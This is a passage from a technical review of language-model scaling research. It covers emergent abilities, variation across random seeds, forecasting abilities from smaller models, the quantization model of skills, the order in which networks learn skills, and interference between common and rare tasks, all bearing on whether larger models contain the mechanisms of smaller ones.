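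This explains why size thresholds have proved unreliable. Du and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA-13B. This 13-billion-parameter model can outscore the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less training compute, because Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text.

The single curve is good evidence that size has little effect on these scores beyond its effect on loss, at least among models with the same design and training text. But the curve only shows average scores, and two models with the same loss and score may get different questions right. It also doesn't explain why scores on exams and word problems in two languages all start to improve near a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues can only suggest that these tasks are harder than the other eight. They compare the effect to grokking, in which a network goes from guessing to near-perfect answers on new examples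 long after it has memorised its training examples, but they do not look inside their models for a mechanism that forms at that loss.

### Same size, different outcomes

Researchers usually train one model at each size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, differing only in their random seeds. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, which require a method that works beyond the lengths seen in training. The networks wrote the last digit first and had markers to help them line up the digits.

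At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average score then climbs evenly from 18% to 72%. A researcher with one run per size might get 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, which looks like a threshold at the third size. Another might get 90%, 0%, 90% and 90%, which looks like an ability that disappears and returns. Zhao and colleagues could draw either a sharp jump or a nearly straight line by picking different seeds from their collection.

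The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a measure that has no cutoff, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so the scoring rule did not cause them.

Part of the change was still sudden. Successful runs first appeared at three layers in networks with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied width instead. They take these sizes to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model at each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

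Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this by partly retraining two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the final table, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions of the smaller model fell into two groups. One group scored near 0%, well below what guessing would score, because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored 25% or more. All 80 versions of the larger model scored around 25% or higher.

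This is weaker evidence about the effect of size than the addition experiment. The 80 versions shared almost all their starting parameters, and the failures were mainly in format. The larger model also went through the training data five times and the smaller one twice, so some of the larger model's advantage may come from extra training. The smaller model's split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, so it did not depend on a cutoff.

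A third experiment tested whether networks learn the rule for forming English questions. To turn "My unicorn that can sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary of the main clause to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn that can sing move?" A network could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Can my unicorn that sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and other sentences gave varying amounts of evidence for the correct one. When the training data mostly favored the correct rule, networks with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but a few scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. More layers therefore made the networks more consistent but did not guarantee that they would learn the correct rule.

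### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

If small models already contain the beginnings of an ability, researchers may be able to forecast when larger ones will show it. Snell and colleagues tried this with fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning made scores rise above guessing at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model, than prompting alone did. More examples moved the turning point further. They described the score of a model with loss L as

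score = base + slope × max(E − L, 0)

so that it stays flat until the loss falls below E and then rises in a straight line. The turning point E depends on the number of examples n:

E(n) = C + k × (log n)^α

Snell and colleagues estimated all the constants together from many fine-tuning runs. To forecast the turning point for models without fine-tuning, they then reduced n to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

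Snell and colleagues used saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA family, which scored close to guessing on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical). The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models do better than guessing on all four, so they could be used to check the forecasts. On every task, the forecast fell within 0.1 of the true turning point, measured in loss. Snell and colleagues then left out the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. The method worked with 4.3 times less training compute than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

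These forecasts predict something the smaller models' ordinary scores did not reveal, but a small error in the predicted loss can mean a large error in the predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 0.16%. They put the turning point at a loss 0.15 lower, and estimate that LLaMA 2 would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on. OpenAI has forecast performance from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, as Snell and colleagues note, but only for abilities the smaller models had already begun to show.

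Loss is easier to forecast than ability, but forecasting it from small models still takes care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million. Whether the law worked depended mostly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

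Small models need a longer search for good settings because fewer settings work well for them. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of random settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. If a developer tunes models of every size with the same modest effort, the small ones will tend to fall further short of their best, and the benefit of size will look greater than it is. This could partly explain an apparent jump in ability.

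The test models were only about eight times the size of the largest models in the fit, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors grow as the law is extended. To predict ability from loss, they rely on work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses are equal. This agrees with Du's single curve and extends it to different designs, but it does not show what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached. Lourie and colleagues also cite their own earlier result from 2025, in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. Small runs can predict the loss of somewhat larger ones quite well. For abilities that the small models do not yet show, Snell's fine-tuning method gives some warning, but only for models trained with a few times more compute.

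### What a jump implies for containment

Containment means that the larger model has the smaller model's circuits, so even a completely new ability in the larger model is not evidence against it. The accounts of emergence differ in what they suggest the smaller model was doing before the jump in ability.

If the scoring rule produced the jump, the small model may already use the larger model's method and simply make more mistakes. Functional containment could then hold for that task. If the ability needs a mechanism that forms only below a certain loss or above a certain capacity, the small model got its wrong answers by a different method. The larger model might keep that method alongside the new one, override it or lose it. The fine-tuning results fit either case. Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the small model already had or speeds up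 the formation of a new one.

Because of variation between seeds, a larger network may lack an ability that a smaller one has, even when growth makes that ability more likely. Suppose that 30% of small networks and 70% of larger ones learn to add long numbers. If we compare a small network that succeeded with a larger one picked at random, the larger one will fail 30% of the time, and containment fails for those pairs. The larger size doesn't explain these failures, because a second small network, the baseline here, would fail 70% of the time. The same caution applies to the grammar networks and to reports of inverse scaling, where scores fall as models grow.

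We cannot tell which mechanism a model uses from the shape of an accuracy curve. For example, two small models could add four-digit numbers and both get 60% of the digits right. The first adds column by column and carries, but often makes mistakes. The second cannot carry, so it gets the last digit from memorised pairs and estimates the first from the size of the numbers. If errors are independent, both get about 13% of whole answers right. A larger model that carries correctly and gets 98% of digits right scores 92%. Accuracy rises from 13% to 92% whichever small model we start from, but only the first small model uses the same method as the larger one.

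The second model should do much better on sums that need no carrying than on the rest, so comparing the two would give some evidence. A more direct test is to patch the part of the network that seems to hold the carry with its value from a sum where the carry is different. If the model uses that value to add, the next digit in its answer should change by one.

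## The theory that larger models add skills in a fixed order

A model's loss could fall smoothly while particular abilities improve suddenly if the model learned thousands of separate skills, each one abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues built a theory of scaling on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They call the skills quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete packets. A quantum might be a single fact, such as the capital of Peru, or a small algorithm, such as one for continuing a numbered list. Some quanta help predict far more text than others. In this theory, models of all sizes learn quanta in the same order, starting with the most useful, and larger models learn more of them.

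If models add skills in a fixed order as they grow, a larger model has every skill a smaller one has, plus more. Few accounts of scaling imply this so directly. Eric Michaud restated the theory in January 2026, in the essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*.

### From skills to a power law

Rank the quanta by how often they help, and let p_k be the share of tokens whose prediction uses quantum number k. The theory assumes that these shares follow a power law:

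p_k = k^−(a+1) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one quantum, and learning that quantum always lowers the loss on the token by the same amount, g. The scaling law then takes three steps:

1. A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays the extra g on every token that needs a later one. Its excess loss, meaning its loss above L0, is g × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).
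2. The area under the curve k^−(a+1) beyond n is n^−a / a, which is close to the sum of all those later terms. The excess loss is therefore proportional to n^−a.
3. If every quantum takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about n = N/c of them. Its excess loss is proportional to (N/c)^−a, and since c is constant, to N^−a.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent a at 0.076, so a model with ten times the parameters has 10^−0.076, or about 84%, of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters. The table works through the same case using a made-up figure of 10,000 parameters per quantum.

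| Parameters | Quanta learned | Share of tokens that need a quantum the model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 57% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 48% |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 40% |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 34% |

Progress is slow because rare skills together account for so much of the text. The rate depends on the estimate of a. Kaplan's formula has no L0 term. With the corrected value from Besiroglu and colleagues, a = 0.348, increasing the parameters tenfold leaves only 45% of the excess loss.

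The theory also predicts how loss falls with more data. If a model must encounter a quantum a fixed number of times to learn it, the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(a+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the excess loss falls as D^−b with b = a/(a+1). So b should always be smaller than a. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, are fairly close to this prediction, which gives b = 0.25. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, do not fit, because the theory predicts b = 0.26 for that value of a. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and judged them too messy to settle the matter.

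Both sets of constants belong to Hoffmann's formula, which adds the penalties for size and data. A formula based on Michaud's 2026 essay ties the two together:

L(N, D) = L0 + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+a)))^a

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the quanta formula with the additive formula on models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on the same 100 to 400 million tokens. Extra text helped the large models more than the small ones, whereas the additive formula implies an equal benefit. The additive formula had a typical error of 0.027, while the quanta formula had an error of 0.013 with one fewer constant to adjust. A softened version of the quanta formula, with one extra constant, cut the error to 0.008.

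This is good evidence that parameters and data jointly limit a model, but it is not evidence of separate skills, because the formula does not depend on whether learning is abrupt. The correction by Videau and colleagues also raises the sum of the two penalties to a power. Other theories derive power laws without assuming skills. Sharma and Kaplan, for example, derived one from the number of dimensions along which the data varies.

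### Tests on artificial tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on a task they had built to meet its assumptions. Each input consists of 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask depends on three particular bits, such as bits 4, 38 and 71, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which three bits matter for each subtask. The frequencies of the subtasks follow the theory's power law with a = 0.4, so the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

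Researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on data made up of hundreds of subtasks. Each subtask had a rough size threshold below which networks failed and above which they succeeded, and more common subtasks generally had lower thresholds. The average loss still fell along a smooth power law as the networks grew. A smooth curve can therefore be the sum of hundreds of jumps, at least when the data is designed that way.

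The exponents matched less well. The exponent for size was below a when a was small and above it when a was large. Michaud and colleagues suspect that size affects how well training works as well as how much a network can hold. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found a closer match on a related task. Their fitted exponents were 0.203, 0.259 and 0.320, where the theory predicts 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, though they ran only one seed.

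Michaud and colleagues got noisier results when they varied network size than when they varied the data. The runs that varied the data all used the same seed and network size. The researchers tentatively suggest that a network's random starting parameters influence which subtasks it learns. If so, a larger network may fail to learn a subtask that a smaller one has learned, even on a task designed to have a single ranked list of subtasks.

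Unlike this task, real text may also require several skills to predict one token. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on problems whose answer is 1 unless two hidden conditions both hold. In one of these problems, the first condition depended on a single bit and the second on three bits. A network that has learned only the first condition can predict the answer perfectly when that condition fails, but has only even odds of guessing correctly when it holds. Its average loss should be half a bit, where one bit is the loss on a fair coin toss. The network's loss on this problem did stay near half a bit for about 10,000 training steps, then dropped to almost zero. With dozens of skills per token, each drop might be too small to notice, and the loss would seem to improve gradually.

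### Tests on language models

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables. If each token depended on one quantum, its loss would drop at only one model size, and at any given size the tokens would fall into two groups, solved and unsolved. Some tokens did show a single drop, but on most the loss improved at several sizes, and the losses did not form two groups.

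Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if one quantum determines its loss and polygenic if many do. If most tokens are polygenic, the theory can explain why their loss falls smoothly as models grow, but gradual learning would produce the same curves. A sharp drop in a token's loss isn't reliable evidence of a quantum either. Each Pythia size in the comparison was trained only once, so the drop could also come from the random seed.

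Michaud and colleagues looked for the quanta themselves by comparing gradients. A token's gradient lists how much the model's loss on that token would change with a small change in each parameter. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with confidence, excluding those it could predict by simple copying, and sorted them into 400 groups by the similarity of their gradients.

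Many of the groups made sense. One contained examples of continuing a number sequence, although the numbers to predict differed. In most other groups, the examples all had the same predicted token, usually for the same reason.

The theory predicts how quickly group sizes should fall from the largest group to the smallest. Based on the Pythia loss curve, it predicts a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the prediction. It would also agree with any value of a from about 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both 0.076 and 0.348. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 for a network trained on the parity task, where they knew the true slope was −1.4.

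The grouping supports the idea that some of a small model's behaviour can be divided into recognisable pieces. It does not show whether larger Pythia models have the same pieces, because the method required too much computation to run on them. The method also assigns each token to one group, although the loss curves suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta.

### The argument for containment

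The theory's case for containment is an argument from four premises:

1. A model's behaviour decomposes into separate parts.
2. A model has either learned a given part or not.
3. Models of all sizes draw on the same stock of parts.
4. They learn the parts in the same order.

Suppose a small model has learned 1,000 parts and a large one 10,000. Under these premises, the small model has parts 1 to 1,000 and the large one has parts 1 to 10,000, so the small model's parts are the first 1,000 of the large model's. If the parts are algorithms that each model uses on the same inputs, this is functional containment. Behavioural containment follows as long as none of the 9,000 additional parts overrides an older one. Structural containment does not follow, because the premises do not determine where in a network a part is.

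Containment does not require a fixed order. With a = 0.076, quantum 1,000 comes up about 12 times as often as quantum 10,000, so a model that has reached 10,000 will probably have learned quantum 1,000 even if chance disturbs the order a good deal. But quantum 1,100 is only about 10% rarer than quantum 1,000, so two small models that both stop near 1,000 could easily differ by chance in which of these they learn. A version of the theory with a noisy order therefore still predicts that a large model will have nearly all of a small model's quanta, and more of them than a second small model has.

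Random noise would therefore weaken the argument less than a systematic difference between small and large models. The models might regularly use different parts for the same task, or something that changes with size might alter the order in which they add skills.

### Whether the parts are separate and all-or-nothing

Minniti and colleagues tested the first two premises on a small transformer that they trained on only 300 examples to turn digits into English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They looked at how each training update affected each prediction and searched for groups of predictions that improved together. They treated each group as a unit that is either on or off for a given prediction.

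Thirteen such units accounted for 53%, 53% and 45% of the pattern in the transformer's three layers. When the same number of units could have graded and negative strengths, the figures rose to between 75% and 79%. The on-off description captures a lot, then, but it misses much of the pattern even on a task with a few exact rules. Part of the shortfall comes from updates that made some predictions worse, which units with only positive strengths cannot represent. (Such damage is central to a rival explanation of why small models lack rare skills, based on interference between tasks.)

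Minniti and colleagues also built a simplified model from the thirteen units, with about a third of the transformer's parameters. It predicted the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. They had not yet checked whether another training run would produce the same units, and the number of units depends on a cutoff they set.

Michaud and colleagues say the all-or-nothing premise is probably their riskiest. They acknowledge that a smooth theory might be simpler than one with huge numbers of invisible steps, since most of a language model's progress looks gradual. The addition networks of Zhao and colleagues are better evidence for the premise, because most of them either learned to add long numbers or failed, but this evidence covers only one skill.

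### Same family, different members

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested the third premise in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained small networks on group operations, which generalise modular addition. In one task, the network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both in turn.

Mathematicians can write each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. There are several basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations. For modular addition, they correspond to circles on which the numbers lie at different spacings. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that a network uses some of the representations available for its group, multiplies the matrices, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix fits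 the product. All the networks drew on this one family of circuits, but they learned different members of it, and in different orders, from run to run. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later disputed this account of the algorithm, much as other researchers disputed the clock.

The finding is only limited evidence against a fixed list, because every representation is of some use on every problem in the task. The representations therefore don't differ in frequency, and the quantization model doesn't predict the order in which networks learn equally frequent skills. The model could still be right that networks learn a skill needed in every paragraph before one needed once in a million. But where several methods can do the same job, a larger network may learn a different one from the smaller network. The two networks would then share a family of circuits but not the particular circuit. Comparisons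 of circuits across the Pythia models test this more directly for language.

### What else affects the order

How often a task appears in training clearly affects when a network learns it. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 equally difficult parity tasks, each depending on two bits, and found a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and when the network learned it. A correlation of −1 would mean that the network learned the tasks strictly from most common to rarest. In repeats with new seeds or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77.

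Skills also differ in difficulty, and the difficulty of one can depend on which others the network already has. The example that Minniti and colleagues give is computing x^8. Learning this directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. They call the remaining difficulty conditional complexity, and derive the learning order from it roughly as follows. Each training update moves the parameters in the direction that helps most on average over the data. If a share p of the examples needs a skill, the push towards learning it is proportional to p. The time required is then proportional to the skill's conditional complexity divided by p, so a network should next learn the accessible skill with the highest

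priority = demand / conditional complexity

where demand is p. The original quantization model is the special case in which all skills are equally hard.

To test this, Minniti and colleagues designed a parity task with a hierarchy of questions. A parent question asks whether a certain pair of bits contains an odd number of ones. A child question has its own pair of bits, and its answer is 1 unless that pair and the parent's pair each contain an odd number of ones. The network receives the bits, an arbitrary label for the question, and the right answer. It gets no indication that the parent's answer would help with the child question. It can learn the parent question first and reuse the result, or learn the child question directly as a function of four bits.

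The researchers then changed only how often each kind of question came up:

| Child questions per parent question | Cases in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

The formula accounts for this kind of switch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parent has complexity 1 and the child has complexity 3 if the network learns it directly. With 1.1 child questions for every parent question, the parent's priority is 1 and the child's is 1.1/3 = 0.37, so the parent comes first. With five child questions for every parent question, the child's priority is 5/3 = 1.67, so the child comes first.

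So models can learn the same set of questions in different orders. Demand for each skill is the same across models that share their training text, like the Pythia family, but not across models from different developers. Conditional complexity could differ even within a family, because it depends on the network. For instance, a deeper network may build one skill on another more easily. Minniti and colleagues varied the data but not the depth in this comparison, so whether size reorders learning in this way is still a conjecture. Position had only a modest effect in a separate hierarchy of 60 questions, where each further level added about 14% to the learning time after they allowed for frequency.

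### Dominoes and competition between skills

The optimiser also affects when a network learns each skill. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although its frequency would suggest ten times as long. Rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

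Their explanation starts from an optimiser that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and always takes steps of the same length. Suppose that, for one parameter, the common task contributes −1.0 to the gradient and the rare task +0.1. The total is −0.9, so the parameter moves just as it would without the rare task. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's contribution falls to about zero. The rare task alone then determines the sign, and the network learns it with steps of the same length as before. With plain gradient descent, by contrast, step length is proportional to the size of the gradient, so the time needed to learn the rare task grows in proportion to its rarity. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, falls between the two. This may be why Michaud and colleagues, who also used Adam, found that rare parity subtasks took less extra time than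 their theory predicted.

Liu and colleagues describe the competition with a simple equation. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, and p_i is the skill's frequency, then

rate of learning of skill i = r × p_i × u_i / (sum of p_j × u_j over all skills + W)

Here r is an overall speed and W is the effort that goes to no skill. In the extreme case of a strong hierarchy, this reduces to the Domino model, in which each skill starts only when the one before it is complete.

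A strict domino effect looks unlikely for language. In the simulations, the effect was clear only for the first few skills, and only when skill frequencies fell off steeply. Michaud and colleagues inferred shallow slopes for language, and with these the equation gives an order in which the learning of different skills overlaps. When a network is halfway through learning a skill with a frequency of 10%, it has already learned 29% of a skill with a frequency of 5%. The fourth premise then holds, in the sense that the more common skill is always ahead, but the all-or-nothing premise fails. A larger model could therefore be at least as good as a smaller one at every skill without having completed more skills.

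Liu's equation describes how one network changes during training, while the prefix argument compares networks of different sizes. Michaud and colleagues connect the two by treating size and training as separate limits on how many skills a network learns from one ordered list. They acknowledge that this does not account for larger networks also learning more from the same amount of data.

### Shortcuts and their replacement

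A network that learns a child question before its parent has found a shortcut. When child questions were five times as common, a description in which the network learns every question directly matched its loss with an error of 0.070 bits, compared with 0.136 bits for one in which each child could be learned only after its parent. This evidence comes from the loss alone, because nobody examined the inside of the networks to see whether any of them reused the parent's answer.

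Once the network has also learned the parent, it may later replace the shortcut with a method that takes less computation, which is to combine the parent's answer with the child's own two bits. But if the shortcut already gives the right answer every time, switching doesn't reduce the loss. The pressure to switch has to come from something else, such as errors that the shortcut makes on unusual inputs, or weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large parameters. Switching saves more computation when a parent has several children, because every shortcut repeats the parent's work. Something similar happens in grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that networks first memorised modular sums, then formed a general circuit while still using the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers under weight decay.

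The prefix argument would fail if a small model answered the child questions by shortcut and a larger one had replaced that shortcut or never formed it. The larger model would still solve everything the smaller one does, but it would lack one of the smaller model's algorithms. Alternatively, the larger model might be the one that uses shortcuts, because it has room for a separate one for each child. A small model has less room, so it gains more from sharing one parent among many children.

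### New abilities from old skills

Some new abilities may not require a new basic skill. Arora and Goyal proposed in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) that each piece of text draws on a random combination of several basic skills. They measure competence at a skill by how well a model does on the texts that use it. From the assumption that skills combine randomly and the scaling laws, they derive that competence at combinations of skills should improve about as fast as competence at single skills.

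A thousand skills can form more than a million billion different sets of six. No training corpus has examples of more than a small fraction of these sets, so a model that handles most of them must be combining skills it learned from examples of other sets. Explaining a rhyme in a legal contract is an unusual task, for example, but a model might need only what it knows about rhyme, contracts and explanation to do it.

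This theory mostly favors containment, because a larger model could gain many abilities while keeping the smaller model's basic skills and using them more reliably. But the theory takes the basic skills as given, assumes that texts mix them at random, and does not establish that two models carry out a skill in the same way. The quantization model makes the opposite simplification by treating quanta as independent. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy in which some quanta depend on others would be more realistic.

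### Whether any result could refute the theory

In the 2026 essay, Michaud worries that the theory is not falsifiable without an agreed way to find quanta. If the loss on a token improves gradually, the token may depend on many quanta. If a larger model lacks a smaller model's circuit, both models' circuits may implement the same quantum at a more abstract level. If two models learn skills in a different order, conditional complexity may have differed between them. Each of these explanations could be correct, but together they would let the theory fit almost any observation.

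That freedom in the replies disappears once researchers fix a procedure for finding quanta in advance. The procedure would have to recover the right list of quanta on tasks where researchers already know the answer, and give nearly the same list for two models that differ only in their seeds. Researchers could then apply it to a small model and a large one and count how many of the small model's quanta the large one lacks. Gradient grouping gets the frequencies on the parity task noticeably wrong, so it fails the first requirement. The method of Minniti and colleagues has so far been tested only on a tiny transformer with a task whose rules were known beforehand.

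Such a procedure would make it easy to refute the noisy version of the prefix argument, if that version is wrong. This version implies that a larger model lacks fewer of a small model's quanta than a second small model does, and that the quanta the larger model lacks are mostly among the rarest the small model had learned. If larger models regularly lacked common quanta, the theory would be wrong about how models change as they grow.

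## Why small models fail to learn rare and complex tasks

More training text would fix some of a small model's failures, but others remain however long training lasts. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) traces the lasting failures to competition between tasks inside the network. Common tasks take up the capacity that a rare or complex task needs and undo the model's progress on it. This can happen even when the network could represent a good solution to the rare task, so this limit differs from the one that depth sets on what a network can compute.

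### What more data cannot fix

The scaling law L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. Unlimited text would eliminate a small model's data penalty, B/D^b, but not its size penalty, A/N^a. If its loss would still be higher than that of a larger model trained compute-optimally (with the mix of parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for the compute used), no amount of text will let it catch up.

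The formula gives the size at which this happens. At the compute-optimal mix, the data penalty is a/b times the size penalty, so the larger model's loss above L0 is (1 + a/b) × A/N_large^a. The small model can do better than this only if

N_small / N_large > (1 + a/b)^(−1/a)

With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the right-hand side is 0.147, or about one seventh. Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text was close to optimal, and its two penalties add up to 0.156. A model with about 11 billion parameters could just match that total if it had unlimited text. With one billion parameters, the total would never fall below 0.356.

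Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a weaker argument. They base it on the difference between two exponents, 0.46 for unlimited data and 0.34 for compute-optimal training. But 0.46 is not the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the loss, and under the formula both curves fall with the same exponent, a. The difference is also unnecessary to the argument, because the factor 1 + a/b already produces a cutoff.

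A bigger weakness is that a power law may not hold as the amount of data grows without limit. They acknowledge this and use the argument only as motivation. The argument also concerns the average loss, so it does not identify which parts of the text a small model would fail to learn.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

To find out what small networks fail to learn, Huang and colleagues built an artificial problem that mixes 32 tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers with a label for the task. Each task has its own features, which are directions in the space of inputs, and the right answer depends on how far the input extends along each of them. A feature's strength is the error the network makes on the task if it ignores that feature. The network compresses the input into N numbers, where N is its width. Each task has a separate readout that turns those numbers into an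 answer, so the tasks compete only for the N numbers.

The utility of a feature is

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Huang and colleagues prove that a network of width N gets its lowest possible loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility. The network compresses its input, preserving an N-dimensional slice of the input space. Each feature lies inside that slice to a degree between 0 and 1, and the degrees add up to at most N. The loss is the sum of utility × (1 − degree) over all features, so it is lowest when the N highest-utility features have a degree of 1 and the rest have a degree of 0.

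Suppose one task has a frequency of 0.88 and another has a frequency of 0.12, and each has three features with strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The features' utilities are 0.88, 0.22 and 0.098 for the common task, and 0.12, 0.03 and 0.013 for the rare one.

| Width | Feature added | Share of common task captured | Share of rare task captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature (0.88) | 73% | 0% |
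| 2 | Common task, second feature (0.22) | 92% | 0% |
| 3 | Rare task, first feature (0.12) | 92% | 73% |
| 4 | Common task, third feature (0.098) | 100% | 73% |

A network of width 2 could represent the rare task's main feature, but it uses its second dimension for a minor improvement on the common task instead, because that lowers the average loss more.

Complexity has a similar effect. Suppose the rare task's total strength of 1.36 were spread evenly over ten features. Each feature would have a utility of only 0.016, and the network would need a width of 10 to capture 70% of the task, whereas a width of 3 captures 73% with the original strengths.

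In the experiments, the loss on each task closely followed this rule. The simplest test used 32 tasks with one feature each. The rule predicts that the tenth most common task needs a width of 10, the twentieth a width of 20, and so on, and the results agreed to within the spacing of the widths tested. In another test, the wider networks learned even the rarest task, which made up only 0.25% of the examples. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps, but Huang and colleagues extended some to a million. Even then, the narrow networks' error on the tasks they had not learned stayed close to that of always guessing the average.

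They also made the rarer tasks more complex, so that the number of features needed for 90% of a task ranged from 2 to 12. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still predicted the losses well. The most complex task was also the rarest, yet its third feature appeared at a smaller width than later features of some more common tasks, because feature strength in that task declined less from the first feature to the third.

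If all utilities differ, a wider network keeps every feature that a narrower one keeps. The features follow a fixed order, much like the list in the quantization model, but this order depends on strength as well as frequency, and a network can learn part of a task.

However, individual neurons need not match. One network of width 2 might have a neuron for each of the common task's first two features, while another might have one neuron for their sum and one for their difference. Both keep the same subspace of the input, and their readouts recover the same answers from it, but a neuron-by-neuron comparison would find a mismatch. If two features have equal utility and a network has room for only one, which one it keeps is random, and looking at a wider network does not help predict it.

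### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The theorem describes the best solution for each width but not how training reaches it. Huang and colleagues explain this through interference, in which updates for one task undo what the network learned from another:

1. Common tasks dominate the early updates, and the network's directions line up with their features. As the errors on these tasks shrink, their gradients weaken.
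2. A rare example arrives and turns one of the directions slightly towards a feature of the rare task.
3. In a narrow network, that direction was already in use for a common task, so the turn makes the network worse at the common task. The next common examples turn it back.
4. In a wide network, the common tasks leave some directions free. Turning a free direction barely affects the common tasks, so their gradients don't oppose the change. The next rare example builds on it.

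A network with a single neuron shows how fast the forgetting can be. Let θ be the small angle by which a rare example has turned the neuron away from the common task's feature. Every common example then multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. After G common examples in a row, what remains is

θ × e^(−2ηG)

With η = 0.01, about 82% of the progress remains after 10 common examples, but only 14% remains after 100. In a simulation with one task nine times as common as the other, a network with one neuron learned the common task, while a network with two neurons learned both, with each neuron specialising in one.

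A network retains a rare feature only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature the network would otherwise keep. In the two-task example, the second dimension goes to a common feature with a utility of 0.22, which keeps displacing the rare feature, whose utility is 0.12. At width 3, the weakest common feature would have a utility of 0.098, so the rare feature can displace it. Fading gradients from common tasks also explain the Domino effect, but there the rare task is only delayed, whereas a narrow network may never learn it.

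### Withholding the rare task

A network might fail to learn a rare task because it sees too few examples or because it forgets the task between them. To separate these explanations, Huang and colleagues kept the number of examples constant and changed only their spacing. They withheld the rare task for 64 to 1,280 steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. For a task that makes up 0.06% of the training examples, the batch of 512 after a 1,280-step gap contains about 390 rare examples.

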